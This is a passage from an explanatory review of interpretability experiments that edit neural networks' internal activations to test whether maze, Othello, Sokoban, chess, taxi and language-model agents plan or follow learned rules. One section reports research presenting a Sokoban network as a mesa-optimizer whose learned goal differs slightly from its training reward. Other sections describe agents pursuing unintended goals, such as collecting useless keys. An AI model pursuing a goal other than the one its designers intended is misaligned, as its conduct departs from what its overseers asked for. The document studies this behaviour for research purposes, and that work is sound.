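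The researchers then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with a key or the gem in each arm and no locks, so it could have gone straight to the gem. It took the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. A planner whose only goal was the gem would have ignored the keys. Training may have made the agent value keys for their own sake, or it may only have linked seeing a blue key to fetching it. The agent's choice fits both explanations, and it resembles the behaviour of a rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food has lost its value.

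Next, the researchers added the same number to every activation in one layer. When they added 4.8, the agent went for the green key first 94 per cent of the time. When they subtracted 5.8, it went for the red key first 52 per cent of the time. The agent still moved around the maze competently, so the edit had apparently changed its target without impairing its navigation.

The researchers' explanation of why this works suggests that the edit may change the agent's belief about how far the game has got. Activations in that layer are strongly negative in the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each key. Raising all of them makes the start of a game look like a later stage, when the blue key has gone and the green one is next. If that is right, the agent did what it usually does at that stage. The researchers are unsure why lowering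 the activations sends it to the red key. They also caution that adding a constant may work through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses to choose a target.

A more controlled edit set the activations in chosen regions of the maze to zero, a value they often take anyway. In the cross-shaped maze, the agent then avoided those regions and went to the remaining one every time. When the researchers shuffled the objects among the arms, it still avoided the edited regions, whatever they contained. The edit seems to have marked places as finished with rather than made one object more attractive than another. Most of these results come from one saved version of one network, so they may not carry over to others. To tell belief from motive, an experimenter would have to edit each separately in the same agent.

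### Boards that no game can reach

Othello-GPT is a less suitable subject than the mouse in one respect, because it isn't an agent and has no outcome to pursue. As Nanda and colleagues point out, it was trained on random legal moves, whereas a system like AlphaZero learns to win. But the edits to Othello-GPT went further from its training data than the edits in the maze did.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues made 1,000 single-square edits that led to boards a legal game can reach and 1,000 that led to unreachable boards. A board with one disc separated from all the others, for example, is unreachable because every new disc has to be next to an existing one. On the unreachable boards, the network made an average of 0.06 errors per position, compared with 2.59 without the edit. It did no worse there than on the reachable boards, where it averaged 0.12 after an edit.

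An unreachable board can't occur in any training game, so the network wasn't looking up whole boards. The researchers had also tested whether it had memorised sequences of moves. They trained a second network on 20 million games that excluded one of Othello's four possible opening moves. On games that began with the excluded move, its top prediction was illegal 0.02 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent for the original network. They note that different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so some boards in this test may have been familiar even though the sequences were new, which isn't possible for unreachable boards.

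The rules of Othello show why a compact mapping could also pass. A player may put a disc on an empty square if an unbroken line of the opponent's discs runs from that square to one of the player's own discs. If A4 is empty, B4 and C4 hold white discs and D4 holds a black one, Black may play A4 on their turn. If a researcher edits D4 to white and E4 is empty, this line no longer makes A4 legal.

A detector that looks only at these few squares gives the correct answer before and after the edit, whatever is on the rest of the board. It also works on an unreachable board, because changing one square leaves most of the lines as they were. The board as a whole is new, but most of its lines occurred repeatedly in training. A square with m squares beyond it in some direction allows m − 1 lines that way, which gives only 1,036 possible lines over the whole board.

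### Many small rules

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from the summer of 2024, describes 610 such detectors in the network. Each is a neuron (a single unit whose activation can be read as on or off) that detected almost perfectly, across 60,000 boards, whether a line making one particular move legal was present. Such neurons in three of the middle layers covered 75.2 per cent of the 1,036 lines. The share rose to 90.6 per cent with a looser standard of accuracy and the inclusion of neurons that responded to more than one move.

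Each neuron contributes little. Switching off such neurons in the layers from the middle to near the end lowered the probability of the move in question by 1.5 per cent on average. In the last layer, switching them off raised it by 15 per cent, so those neurons make legal moves less likely. The report suggests that they even out the probabilities, since the training moves were equally likely. Other neurons respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which is useful because edge and corner squares become legal late in the game.

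The network seems to work out the state of the board in a similar way. One rule in its early layers in effect shifts its estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "the opponent's" if the latest move was A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. The rule is wrong whenever B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers then have to correct it. The researchers' best guess was that the whole algorithm is a collection of independent rules like this one, though they could not exclude a single concise algorithm as well.

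This is an argument about how Othello-GPT computes and uses the board, though people have sometimes taken it as an argument against its having a world model. The edits had already shown that the network's predictions depend on the board feature. In an appendix to their paper on definitions, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that if a network meets their definition only approximately, that is evidence for a world model that explains part of its behaviour, with miscellaneous rules explaining the rest. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) focuses on the rules in individual neurons, but it too describes a network that first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

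A reader of the 2024 report doubted whether a network built like Othello-GPT could track the board without relying on rules that are only usually right. The obvious algorithm updates the board after each move, and it needs the finished board from the previous move to work out which discs flip. But Othello-GPT processes all the moves layer by layer, and the finished board for any move exists only in its later layers, so the early layers can't use it to compute the next one. They have to work with partly computed boards, and rules that are usually right may be about the best they can do.

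Working out which discs flip is the part of the task that needs a transition model, because it depends on what a move does to the board. Othello-GPT must have some of this information, spread over its rules, to track a game. The edits don't test it, because they overwrite the board state the network has already computed, and the network then only has to read off the legal moves. The transition information also concerns moves that players have already made, and the network was never trained to choose a move by its consequences.

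## What do edits that force a multi-step detour rule out?

A detour is a route whose first steps lead away from the target because the direct way is closed. Forcing one is a harder test than moving the cheese around an open floor, because the move that looks best from where the agent stands is wrong. A planner should still find the right move, but a compact rule may not. A successful detour rules out only the compact rules that could not have produced it.

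### Two gaps in the wall

Suppose the wall in column 4 of the five-by-five maze has two gaps instead of one. The mouse stands beside the wall at row 2, column 3, and can reach the cheese in column 5 through either gap.

Suppose the mouse starts in row 2, the cheese is in row 3, and the wall between them has gaps in rows 1 and 3. The mouse goes one step down and two to the right. The researcher then moves the lower gap to row 5. The route through that gap now takes seven steps (three down, two right, two up), while the route through row 1 takes five (one up, two right, two down). The mouse should now go up, even though the cheese is below it. A mouse that just moves towards the cheese goes down and gets stuck against the wall in row 3.

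A mouse that always takes the nearest gap passes this test, because the gap in row 1 is also the nearest. To detect this, the researcher can put gaps in rows 1 and 4 and move the cheese from row 1 to row 4. The gap in row 1 is one step away and the gap in row 4 is two, but the whole route to the cheese takes six steps through row 1 and only four through row 4. A mouse taking the shortest route to the cheese should therefore go down, while one that takes the nearest gap goes up.

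Few arrangements distinguish a mouse that follows the nearest-gap rule from one that plans. With the mouse in column 3, there are 250 arrangements (5 rows for the mouse, 5 for the cheese and 10 ways to place two gaps). If the rule breaks ties towards the cheese, it takes an unnecessarily long route in only 8 of them. A researcher who tested random arrangements would see the mouse take a shortest route about 97 per cent of the time and could easily mistake it for a planner.

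It is tempting to conclude that a mouse that passes both edits must add up the steps of each route. But a shorter rule also passes both. With the mouse, gap and cheese again in rows r, g and t, the count from the one-gap maze comes to

|r − g| + 2 + |g − t|

steps. Every gap between the mouse's row and the cheese's row gives the same total, and each row beyond them adds two steps. So the gap nearest to the halfway point between the two rows is always on a shortest route. A mouse could learn "take the gap nearest halfway" and be right in all 250 arrangements without computing the length of any route.

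This rule fails if we add a wall at row 2, column 5 to the arrangement with gaps in rows 1 and 5 and the cheese in row 3. The gap in row 1 then leads to a dead end, so the mouse can reach the cheese only by the seven-step route through row 5. This table gives the first step that each kind of mouse takes.

| Mouse | Gaps in rows 1 and 5, cheese in row 3 | Gaps in rows 1 and 4, cheese in row 4 | Gaps in rows 1 and 5, cheese in row 3, dead end behind row 1 |
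|---|---|---|---|
| Moves towards the cheese | Down (wrong) | Down | Down, then gets stuck |
| Takes the nearest gap | Up | Up (wrong) | Up (wrong) |
| Takes the gap nearest halfway | Up | Down | Up (wrong) |
| Planner | Up | Down | Down |

Someone could write a rule for the dead end too, so no short list of detours excludes every shortcut. But each new detour excludes the rules that fail it, and the remaining rules need more and more information about which squares connect. Tolman and Honzik's rats used this kind of information when they skipped the middle path, while an agent with only one-step goals can do without it.

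### Editing which squares connect

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited something close to the mouse's gap feature. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on mazes written as text. Each text listed the pairs of connected squares in random order, then the start and the target, and the network had to write out the path one square at a time. The two networks they studied solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of mazes.

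The researchers found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list of candidates. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need a researcher to decide beforehand what to look for. In one of the transformers, each connection between two squares had its own feature. In the other, each connection involved two features, one specific to it and one shared by all connections. The researchers think earlier attempts to edit such networks with probes failed because pushing the activations in a single direction would also have disturbed the shared feature.

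They then switched connections on or off, using 200 example mazes for each feature. They switched a connection on by setting its feature to the highest value seen in a small sample, and off by setting it to zero. The network's path changed to suit the edited maze, but adding connections worked better than removing them. The researchers interpreted this as an asymmetry in how the networks use their features.

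The mazes may explain part of the difference. They had no loops, so each had only one path from start to target. Removing a connection on that path leaves no route, so the network has no correct answer. Adding a connection between two squares opens a second route between them, which may be shorter. Removing a connection therefore couldn't force a detour, whereas closing a gap in the mouse's maze would. Forcing one would have required mazes with at least two routes from start to target.

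The networks also handled mazes with more connections than any in training, provided the extra connections came from edits. They failed when the researchers supplied the same mazes as text. The later layers could evidently use a larger map than the early layers could build from a longer text, so testing with text alone would have underestimated how well the networks find routes.

### Pushing a Sokoban agent off its route

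Sokoban is well suited to studying detours because the agent can push boxes but not pull them. One careless push can make a level unsolvable, so good play often begins with a move that seems to lead away from the solution. Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million steps on levels with four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight board, after which it solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels.

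Each layer of the network has a grid of activations that matches the board, with 32 numbers per square. Linear probes could read two features from those numbers: the direction in which the agent will move when it next steps onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either feature can also be "never". When drawn as arrows on the board, the features trace routes from boxes to targets, with occasional mistakes that the network usually corrects a few steps later.

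These features describe what the agent is going to do, whereas a cheese or gap feature describes the surroundings. Editing them changes the plan but not the network's record of the world. Such an edit can show that the plan controls the agent's moves, but not that the agent would make a new plan if its record of the walls changed.

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without an edit, the agent took the short route. The edit added the probe's "never" vector to the squares of the short route and a direction vector to the first square of the long route. The edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

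| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path | Same, with random vectors | Box takes the long route | Same, with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Final | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 98.8 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the results for random vectors varied widely. In the final layer they averaged 27.8 per cent with a standard deviation of 37.9 across five sets of vectors, so at least one set must have sent the agent the long way on more than two thirds of the levels. Some of the effect on walking may therefore come from disturbing the short path in almost any way. The comparison is much clearer on the box routes, where random vectors in the final layer averaged only 4.1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.4.

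### How much of the long route did the agent find itself?

The researchers added the "never" vectors to the short route at every step of the episode, but they added the direction vector only until the agent had stepped onto the first square of the long path or pushed the box off its starting square. After that, the agent had to complete the long route with no edit marking it. If the researchers had added direction vectors at every square, the agent would only have been following instructions.

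On the walking levels, this left the agent little to work out. It was already on the long path, and the edit still marked the short path as out of use, so a rule like "keep following the open path" might have been enough. The box levels were harder because whenever a box's route turns, the agent has to walk round to another side of the box to push it again, and the edits contained nothing about those walks.

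The researchers also tried the direction vector without marking the short route. The success rate fell in both kinds of level, but far more for the agent's own path than for the box routes. They suggest that the network plans the two differently, and that it relies more on avoiding certain squares when planning its own path. The box result is better evidence that the agent largely completed a detour by itself, because it depends less on an edit that lasted the whole episode.

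Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones lowered the success rate, probably because they pushed the activations outside their normal range. Marking extra squares along the long route helped weak edits but harmed strong ones.

### Walls that appear and disappear

Bush and colleagues also changed the real board partway through some episodes. This change appears in the network's input, so it isn't an edit. In five examples, they added a wall across the route that the agent was planning for a box, and each time the agent changed its plan within a few steps to take the box another way. In another five, they removed a wall, which opened a shorter route. The agent switched to it in three examples and kept its old plan in two.

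The two failures may be more informative than the eight successes. Once the wall is gone, the board is an ordinary Sokoban board, so a network that mapped each board directly to a move would respond as if the wall had never been there. The agent would probably have taken the short route on a fresh copy of that board. If so, its persistence must come from a plan stored at an earlier step. The researchers conjecture that the network treats some routes as complete and stops searching once it has one.

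An agent that stores plans may still fail to update them after some changes to the world. It could pass a test in which a wall blocks its route but fail one in which a better route opens. Ten examples on specially designed levels can't show how often agents adapt to either kind of change, but they suggest that researchers should test both.

### Does extra time help?

Researchers treat an agent's ability to benefit from more computation as a sign of planning, because a system that searches can use the extra computation to look further ahead, while a lookup table returns the same entry regardless.

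The Sokoban network does three rounds of computation for each move. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of an episode, which gave it fifteen extra rounds. Over those rounds, the routes that probes read from its activations became better predictions of its later actions.

They then built levels in which the benefit should depend on distance. A corridor has a single entrance, with a target on the entrance square and a box beside it. A second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the first target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, so the agent can never reach the second box. The agent must first push the first box out of the way. Across 80 levels per corridor length, the agent needed no extra time to solve at least half the levels at length 2, two extra steps at length 10, and three at length 14.

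The link with distance fits a search, but other processes could also produce it. Much of this network's computation passes information between neighbouring squares, so information about a distant box would take time to arrive even if the network used it in a fixed response. The agent's plans are more specific evidence of search. In the long corridors, the planned path grew backwards from the far end, square by square, and the plan for the first box changed once that path reached the entrance.

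On another 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none without extra time and most with it. The researchers then withheld the extra time and instead edited the activations to represent a plan to step into the corridor entrance. With suitable edits, the agent solved levels it would otherwise have failed. Extra time therefore seems to help because it lets the network complete this part of the plan. In the second layer, editing the agent's path worked well, while editing the planned box push did no better than random vectors. In the third layer, the box edit worked much better than the path edit. The researchers suggest that the network detects conflicts between its plans at about the second layer.

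### How the Sokoban network builds a route

A detour test can't by itself show how the network gets from a board to a route. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of this process in the weights of another network with the same design. They found that 59 of its 96 channels record paths. In one such channel, a high activation on a square means that a box on that square will move right. When they wiped what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other 37.

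The network starts a route in its first layers, which activate path channels next to the boxes and targets. Learned weights then extend each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Weaker weights let a path turn a corner, so paths tend to go straight until something stops them. Walls contribute negative values, which the same weights carry back along the path, erasing it and allowing an alternative path to grow. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

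The researchers tested the erasing step on a 20-by-20 level where the first path the network tried ended at a wall. They forced the negative values near that wall to be positive. The network no longer gave up the path, and its plan ran straight through the wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the weights contain part of a transition model, because the weights encode which square a box reaches when the agent pushes it in a given direction. The network uses this information to choose moves, so a stimulus-response mapping does not describe this agent well. Neither the success rates on long routes nor the benefit of extra time could have established that alone.

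The network doesn't calculate how long its routes are. The researchers gave it a box with two routes to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and set the starting activations so that each route was missing two squares. The network chose the 13-square route. When the long route was missing three squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. The network seems to choose whichever route connects first. In normal play that is usually the shorter one, because paths grow at a steady rate.

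In the two-gap maze, paths growing from the mouse and from the cheese would normally meet first along the five-step route, and a path into the dead end would never connect. A mouse with this mechanism would therefore pass all three tests in the table without computing the numbers five and seven. This race between paths should probably count as comparing "the consequences of possible routes", because its outcome depends on where each route leads and how long it is.

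Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present the network as an example of a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal of its own through internal reasoning. They say this goal differs slightly from the training reward because the path channels don't represent the reward's 0.1 penalty per step. Their evidence for planning is stronger than their evidence for a stable goal. They report that slightly changing an obstacle or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan the network follows, in ways that don't improve play, and they can't yet explain when the agent switches from one box to another.

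The mechanism also predicts when long detours will fail. Activation fades as a path grows, and in large levels the network's plans die out after roughly 10 to 15 squares. The network trained on 10 by 10 boards, counting the outer walls, and it solved the level with the misleading wall at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30 or 40 by 40. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain the paths by 1.2, it solved the 40 by 40 version. Someone who saw only the failure on the larger level might have concluded that the network couldn't plan.

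Their results also qualify the earlier success rates. On 10,000 ordinary moves, they measured how often an edit could make the agent take a different move of their choosing. Editing with the probe vectors for box movements worked 82.5 per cent of the time, but the vectors for the agent's own movements worked only 20.7 per cent. They argue that probes also pick up channels that merely correlate with the plan. The tests differ, because Bush and colleagues designed their levels to offer two routes, and the agent-movement features matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Even so, the 98.8 per cent success rate on the designed levels probably overstates how well the agent-movement features control the agent in general.

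Taufeeque and colleagues found similar path channels and weights in four more networks they trained separately. All of them had the same design, with activations laid out like the board, which makes it easy to grow a path square by square. Networks with other designs might learn something else.

### Sacrifices in chess

A sacrifice in chess is also a detour, because a player gives up a piece now to win a few moves later. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for such planning in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate search through future moves, but they used only the network, which takes a single board position and outputs a probability for each legal move.

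In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used, White moves a knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. The network has to choose the knight move from the first board. They asked whether the network's activations already contain the rook move, the third move counting both players' turns.

They altered each puzzle slightly, for example by adding or removing a piece, so that Leela's preferred move changed but a weaker network's choice barely did. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle and replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. In layer 10, replacing the activations at the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most important other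 square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the square that differed between the boards.

The network has 360 attention heads, which move information between squares. One head often carries information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. Setting a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Another 78 heads follow the ways that knights, bishops or rooks move. Like the Sokoban weights, these heads encode where a piece could go next.

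The researchers kept only the 22,500 puzzles, out of 900,000, that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In 83 per cent of these, compared with 47 per cent of the original set, the first two moves landed on the same square, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker where the two squares differed. So the experiment shows that look-ahead exists in Leela, but not how often Leela uses it. The measurements also show only how much an edit damages the correct move, whereas rerouting would require the network to find the right move for the edited board.

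According to Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Leela's network can process information about boards up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but how it does so varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analyses of Jenner and colleagues on puzzles where the network drops a correct solution, to test whether look-ahead breaks down there or runs normally but is overridden. It argues that learned priors, the network's general preferences for certain kinds of move, override look-ahead.

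A network might work out a detour and then not take it. The maze network of Mini and colleagues may have had a similar problem, since its pull towards the top right corner competed with its pull towards the edited cheese. So a failed detour is weaker evidence against planning than a successful one is for it, unless the researcher can also examine what the network computed along the way.

### Forced turns in Manhattan

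The taxi networks are another case in which a failed detour is easy to misread. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) trains transformers on sequences of turns through Manhattan's streets, then has them generate routes from one place to another. At each turn, with a fixed probability, the test replaces the network's choice with another legal turn, either a random one or the one the network ranked lowest. It does not edit the activations directly.

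A network trained on shortest routes reached its destination 99 per cent of the time without interference. When 1 per cent of its turns were replaced at random, it succeeded 69 per cent of the time, and at 10 per cent of turns, only 8 per cent. A network trained on random walks still succeeded 97 per cent of the time when half its turns were random, and 74 per cent when three quarters were. When three quarters of its turns were instead replaced with its lowest-ranked choice, it succeeded 51 per cent of the time.

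The paper treats the failures as a practical consequence of an incoherent world model. Differences in training data also explain much of the gap between the two networks. The first network trained only on shortest routes, so even one forced turn can put it in an unfamiliar situation. The second trained on random walks, which can go anywhere, so many of these detours were close to plain edits for it, and its success on them rules out less than its high scores suggest.

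*World Modeling in Transformers* examined the internals of the random-walk network, TaxiGPT, during detours. Its test forced the least likely legal turn that still left enough moves to reach the destination, and did so three quarters of the time. Over 10,000 rides, the network stopped at the destination in 63.6 per cent, made an illegal move in 25.6 per cent and stopped in the wrong place in 10.7 per cent.

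A single forced turn did little immediate damage. Repeated forced turns left the taxi a median of about 30 moves from its destination by the sixtieth move, along routes that training made very unlikely. On these rides, the network represented the taxi's position more weakly. When the researchers edited the position feature, the rides recovered, which fits their finding that TaxiGPT's mistakes come from losing track of its position, not from a faulty map.

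## What have studies of language-model agents found?

A language-model agent receives its goal in words, such as "reach the square marked G", so researchers at least know what they asked for. They had to guess the maze network's goal from its training. Editing a language-model agent is harder because the description of its surroundings stays in the text. The model can reread that text at every step, so an edit to the activations competes with the original description. So far, such edits have rerouted language-model agents much less reliably than they rerouted the maze and Sokoban networks.

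### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model receives a grid as rows of symbols, with A for its position, G for the goal and # for walls. It writes out some reasoning, names one move, receives the updated grid, and repeats. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floor to mazes without loops. The share of moves on a shortest route fell from 97.3 per cent in the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent in the largest, and from 100 per cent on open floor to 66.6 per cent in mazes without loops.

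The agent's written reasoning affects how we should classify it, because the agent could work out a route in the text, one square at a time, even if no layer of the network compares routes.

The researchers then reflected, rotated and transposed 300 grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how often the agent succeeded or chose a best move. This counts against a strong preference for one corner, like the maze network's preference for the top right. But a rotated random grid is also a random grid, so the test could detect little besides such a preference. A rule such as "step towards G unless a wall is in the way" treats all four directions alike, so it would also score about the same before and after the changes.

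Arghal and colleagues had first tried a version in which fog hid any squares the agent had not yet seen. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly, walked into walls, and headed for dead ends it had already found. The more capable GPT-5.1-Thinking made the same mistakes, except that it didn't walk into walls. In their reasoning, both models concentrated on the next step and ignored their earlier moves. The researchers dropped this version because they couldn't tell whether the agents lacked the ability or the goal.

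### A key that opens nothing

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. Only 2.8 per cent of all moves were non-optimal, however, and some of those would have gone towards the key by chance.

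A third grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grid without a key. That is a small difference for about a hundred pairs of runs.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the goal in the prompt conflicts with an association from training, where keys usually mean progress in a game. The prompt may also have contributed, because it explained at length that the agent must collect a key before it can open a door. The agent may have had a second, weaker goal of collecting keys, or it may only have learned to move towards a key when it sees one. The same question applies to the Heist agent that fetched a blue key when there were no locks. Either way, the goal of reaching G predicts most but not all of the language-model agent's moves.

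### Comparing moves with the decoded map

Arghal and colleagues also asked whether the agent's mistakes made sense given its internal record of the grid. They trained probes on activations from the last few tokens (units of text, such as words or symbols) before the model starts to reason. The probes predict whether each square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

A probe with an extra layer was about 70 to 75 per cent accurate. On 11 by 11 grids it reached 75.7 per cent, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe, so the probe with the extra layer may be doing some of the computation itself, as with Othello-GPT. The map it produces is blurred, with several neighbouring squares marked as the goal and walls often missing, although its best guess for the goal is usually within two squares of the right place. Accuracy drops to about 60 per cent after the model has finished reasoning.

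The researchers computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves were right on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate map rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

This comparison resembles an edit, except that the internal record differs from the real surroundings because the network has made a mistake. The researcher can again check whether the agent's move fits the record or the surroundings.

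The evidence is only correlational, though, because nobody controlled the mistake. If the network's early layers encoded a row of a large grid incorrectly, the error could change both the activations that the probe decodes and, by a separate path, the move. The move would then match the decoded map without depending on it, so editing the map would not change the move.

A reactive rule could also produce the match. Suppose the goal, G, is three squares to the right, behind a wall, and the best first move is up, to get around it. An agent that simply steps towards G moves right. If the probe has missed the wall, moving right is also best on the decoded map, so the mistake looks like a sensible move based on a wrong belief. The match was highest in grids with few walls (88.4 per cent) and lowest in full mazes (37.4 per cent), as we would expect from such a rule, but a planner with an imprecise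 map could produce the same pattern.

The reverse comparison is less favourable to the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6 per cent were right on the true grid at size 7, and 61.1 per cent at size 15. The agent's moves also fitted the true grid better overall, at about 87 per cent on average. Arghal and colleagues suggest that choosing one best guess for each position discards the network's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the moves fitted the decoded maps better than the true grid. But some of that improvement is automatic if a move counts as right whenever it suits any candidate.

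### Copying activations from another grid

Arghal and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment to test whether the agent's moves depend on its internal record. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They made pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs in which the two grids shared no best move and the model had chosen a best move in each. They then patched activations from one run into the other and checked whether the move changed to match the run the activations came from.

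Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. The attempts covered an early, a middle and a late layer, and either the tokens that describe the grid or the tokens just before and after the reasoning. Copying every layer together changed the move, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer. In control pairs where the best move was the same in both grids, copying left the move unchanged all 144 times, so the procedure itself did not disrupt the model.

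The successful cases are weaker evidence of a stable goal than they appear. The rest of the network gets information about the grid only through the activations at the grid tokens, so replacing them in every layer is almost the same as giving the model the other grid as input. Copying the final activations at the token before the answer copies the answer itself, because the model computes its next token from them. A lookup table that turned each grid's text into a move would respond the same way to both changes.

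The failures are just as hard to interpret. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the single-layer edits may have failed because the map is spread over many layers, but other tokens may instead have already picked up the original information. Either could happen in a planner or in a stimulus-response mapping. The experiment therefore doesn't yet provide the rerouting that the two explanations are meant to account for, and the researchers describe the causal link between the representations and the behaviour as an open challenge.

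### What the follow-up found

*The belief-action gap in language model agents*, an October 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, studied GPT-OSS-20B again, this time in a single 9 by 9 grid with a key and a locked door. Before the model began to reason, probes correctly identified whether it had the key and whether the door was open in all held-out cases. They placed the agent within one square of its true position 95.5 per cent of the time. The information was often present even when the agent moved badly. In three failures, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered in a separate query that the way was blocked.

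The researchers also used inverse reinforcement learning to look for the agent's goal. They computed a value for each state from the model's activations, fitting the values so that the agent's moves tended to lead to higher-valued neighbouring states. The fitted values predicted 29.2 per cent of held-out moves when computed from activations before the reasoning, and 45.2 per cent when computed from activations after it. Guessing among four moves would get 25 per cent. The same method predicted the choices of an optimal planner much better. So either the agent didn't choose by a fixed ranking of states, or the activations didn't contain the right information to find that ranking.

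To see when the agent decides, the researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced an immediate answer. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through. In the 753 decisions where the text stated a choice, the preference nearly always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens. When they transplanted the beginning of the reasoning from one decision to another, the model's forced move followed the transplanted text. Their edits to activations during the reasoning gave only limited control over the move.

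The transplant shows that much of the decision depends on the reasoning text, but it doesn't show how the model reached that decision. A model that plans its route in writing would follow transplanted reasoning, but so would one that only maps what the text favours to a move.

### Putting facts in the prompt

Text can have a much larger effect than edits to activations. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had one language model set sub-goals and another choose the moves in games such as Sokoban. They found that the two models often disagreed about what was on the board. To measure the effect of such mistakes, they gave the second model either an achievable or a blocked sub-goal in 300 Sokoban positions. They varied only the extra information in its prompt.

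When the sub-goal was blocked, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol handed control back for a new one in 0.4 per cent of responses. This rose to 94.5 per cent when the prompt also contained relevant facts that another model had read from the board. The rate was 0.1 per cent with random facts in the same format and 0.4 per cent with irrelevant text. The effect varied between models, and the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B rose only from 5.0 to 29.2 per cent. When the sub-goal was achievable, GPT-5.6-sol's first move brought it closer 69.9 per cent of the time without extra information, 77.5 per cent with random facts and 94.5 per cent with relevant facts, so part of the gain may have come from the format.

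These results are a useful contrast to an internal edit but can't replace one. The added facts were meant to be true, so the experiment does not test whether the model would follow a false record that conflicts with the real board. The facts also enter as ordinary text that every layer processes, so we can't infer from the response where the model keeps its record of the board, or whether it had one before the facts were added. Li, Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to describe the board as they saw it, but do not assume that these descriptions reveal internal beliefs.

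*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) uses a broader method, with a similar caveat. It changes the prompts, memories and plans that language agents expose, and measures whether the final action follows the decisive fact and ignores irrelevant ones. Its causal claims cover only what the experimenter changed, not a mechanism inside the model.

### From Texas to California

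Editing activations has worked better on single answers than on navigation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a substitute for part of the network from 30 million features that are easier to interpret, used it to trace which features led to an answer, and then tested the trace by editing the original model.

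When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct connection from Dallas to Austin is also active. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

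The swap is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step and uses it, since a network that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas would not have responded this way. But the question involves no actions, so the swap can't test whether the model computes the consequences of actions. Two associations are enough to answer the question, one from Dallas to Texas and one from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The second could be a table with one row per state, and the edit would change which row the model uses, just as editing the gap does for the mouse's table. California and Sacramento must also have appeared together many times in training, so this is a plain edit.

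### A rhyme chosen in advance

The rhyming experiment by Lindsey and colleagues comes closer to testing consequences, because the model has to write several words before it reaches the one that rhymes. They gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line as well as the last word.

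The researchers also activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for example, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". When they made the "green" edit at each token of the carrot poem, it worked only at the line break.

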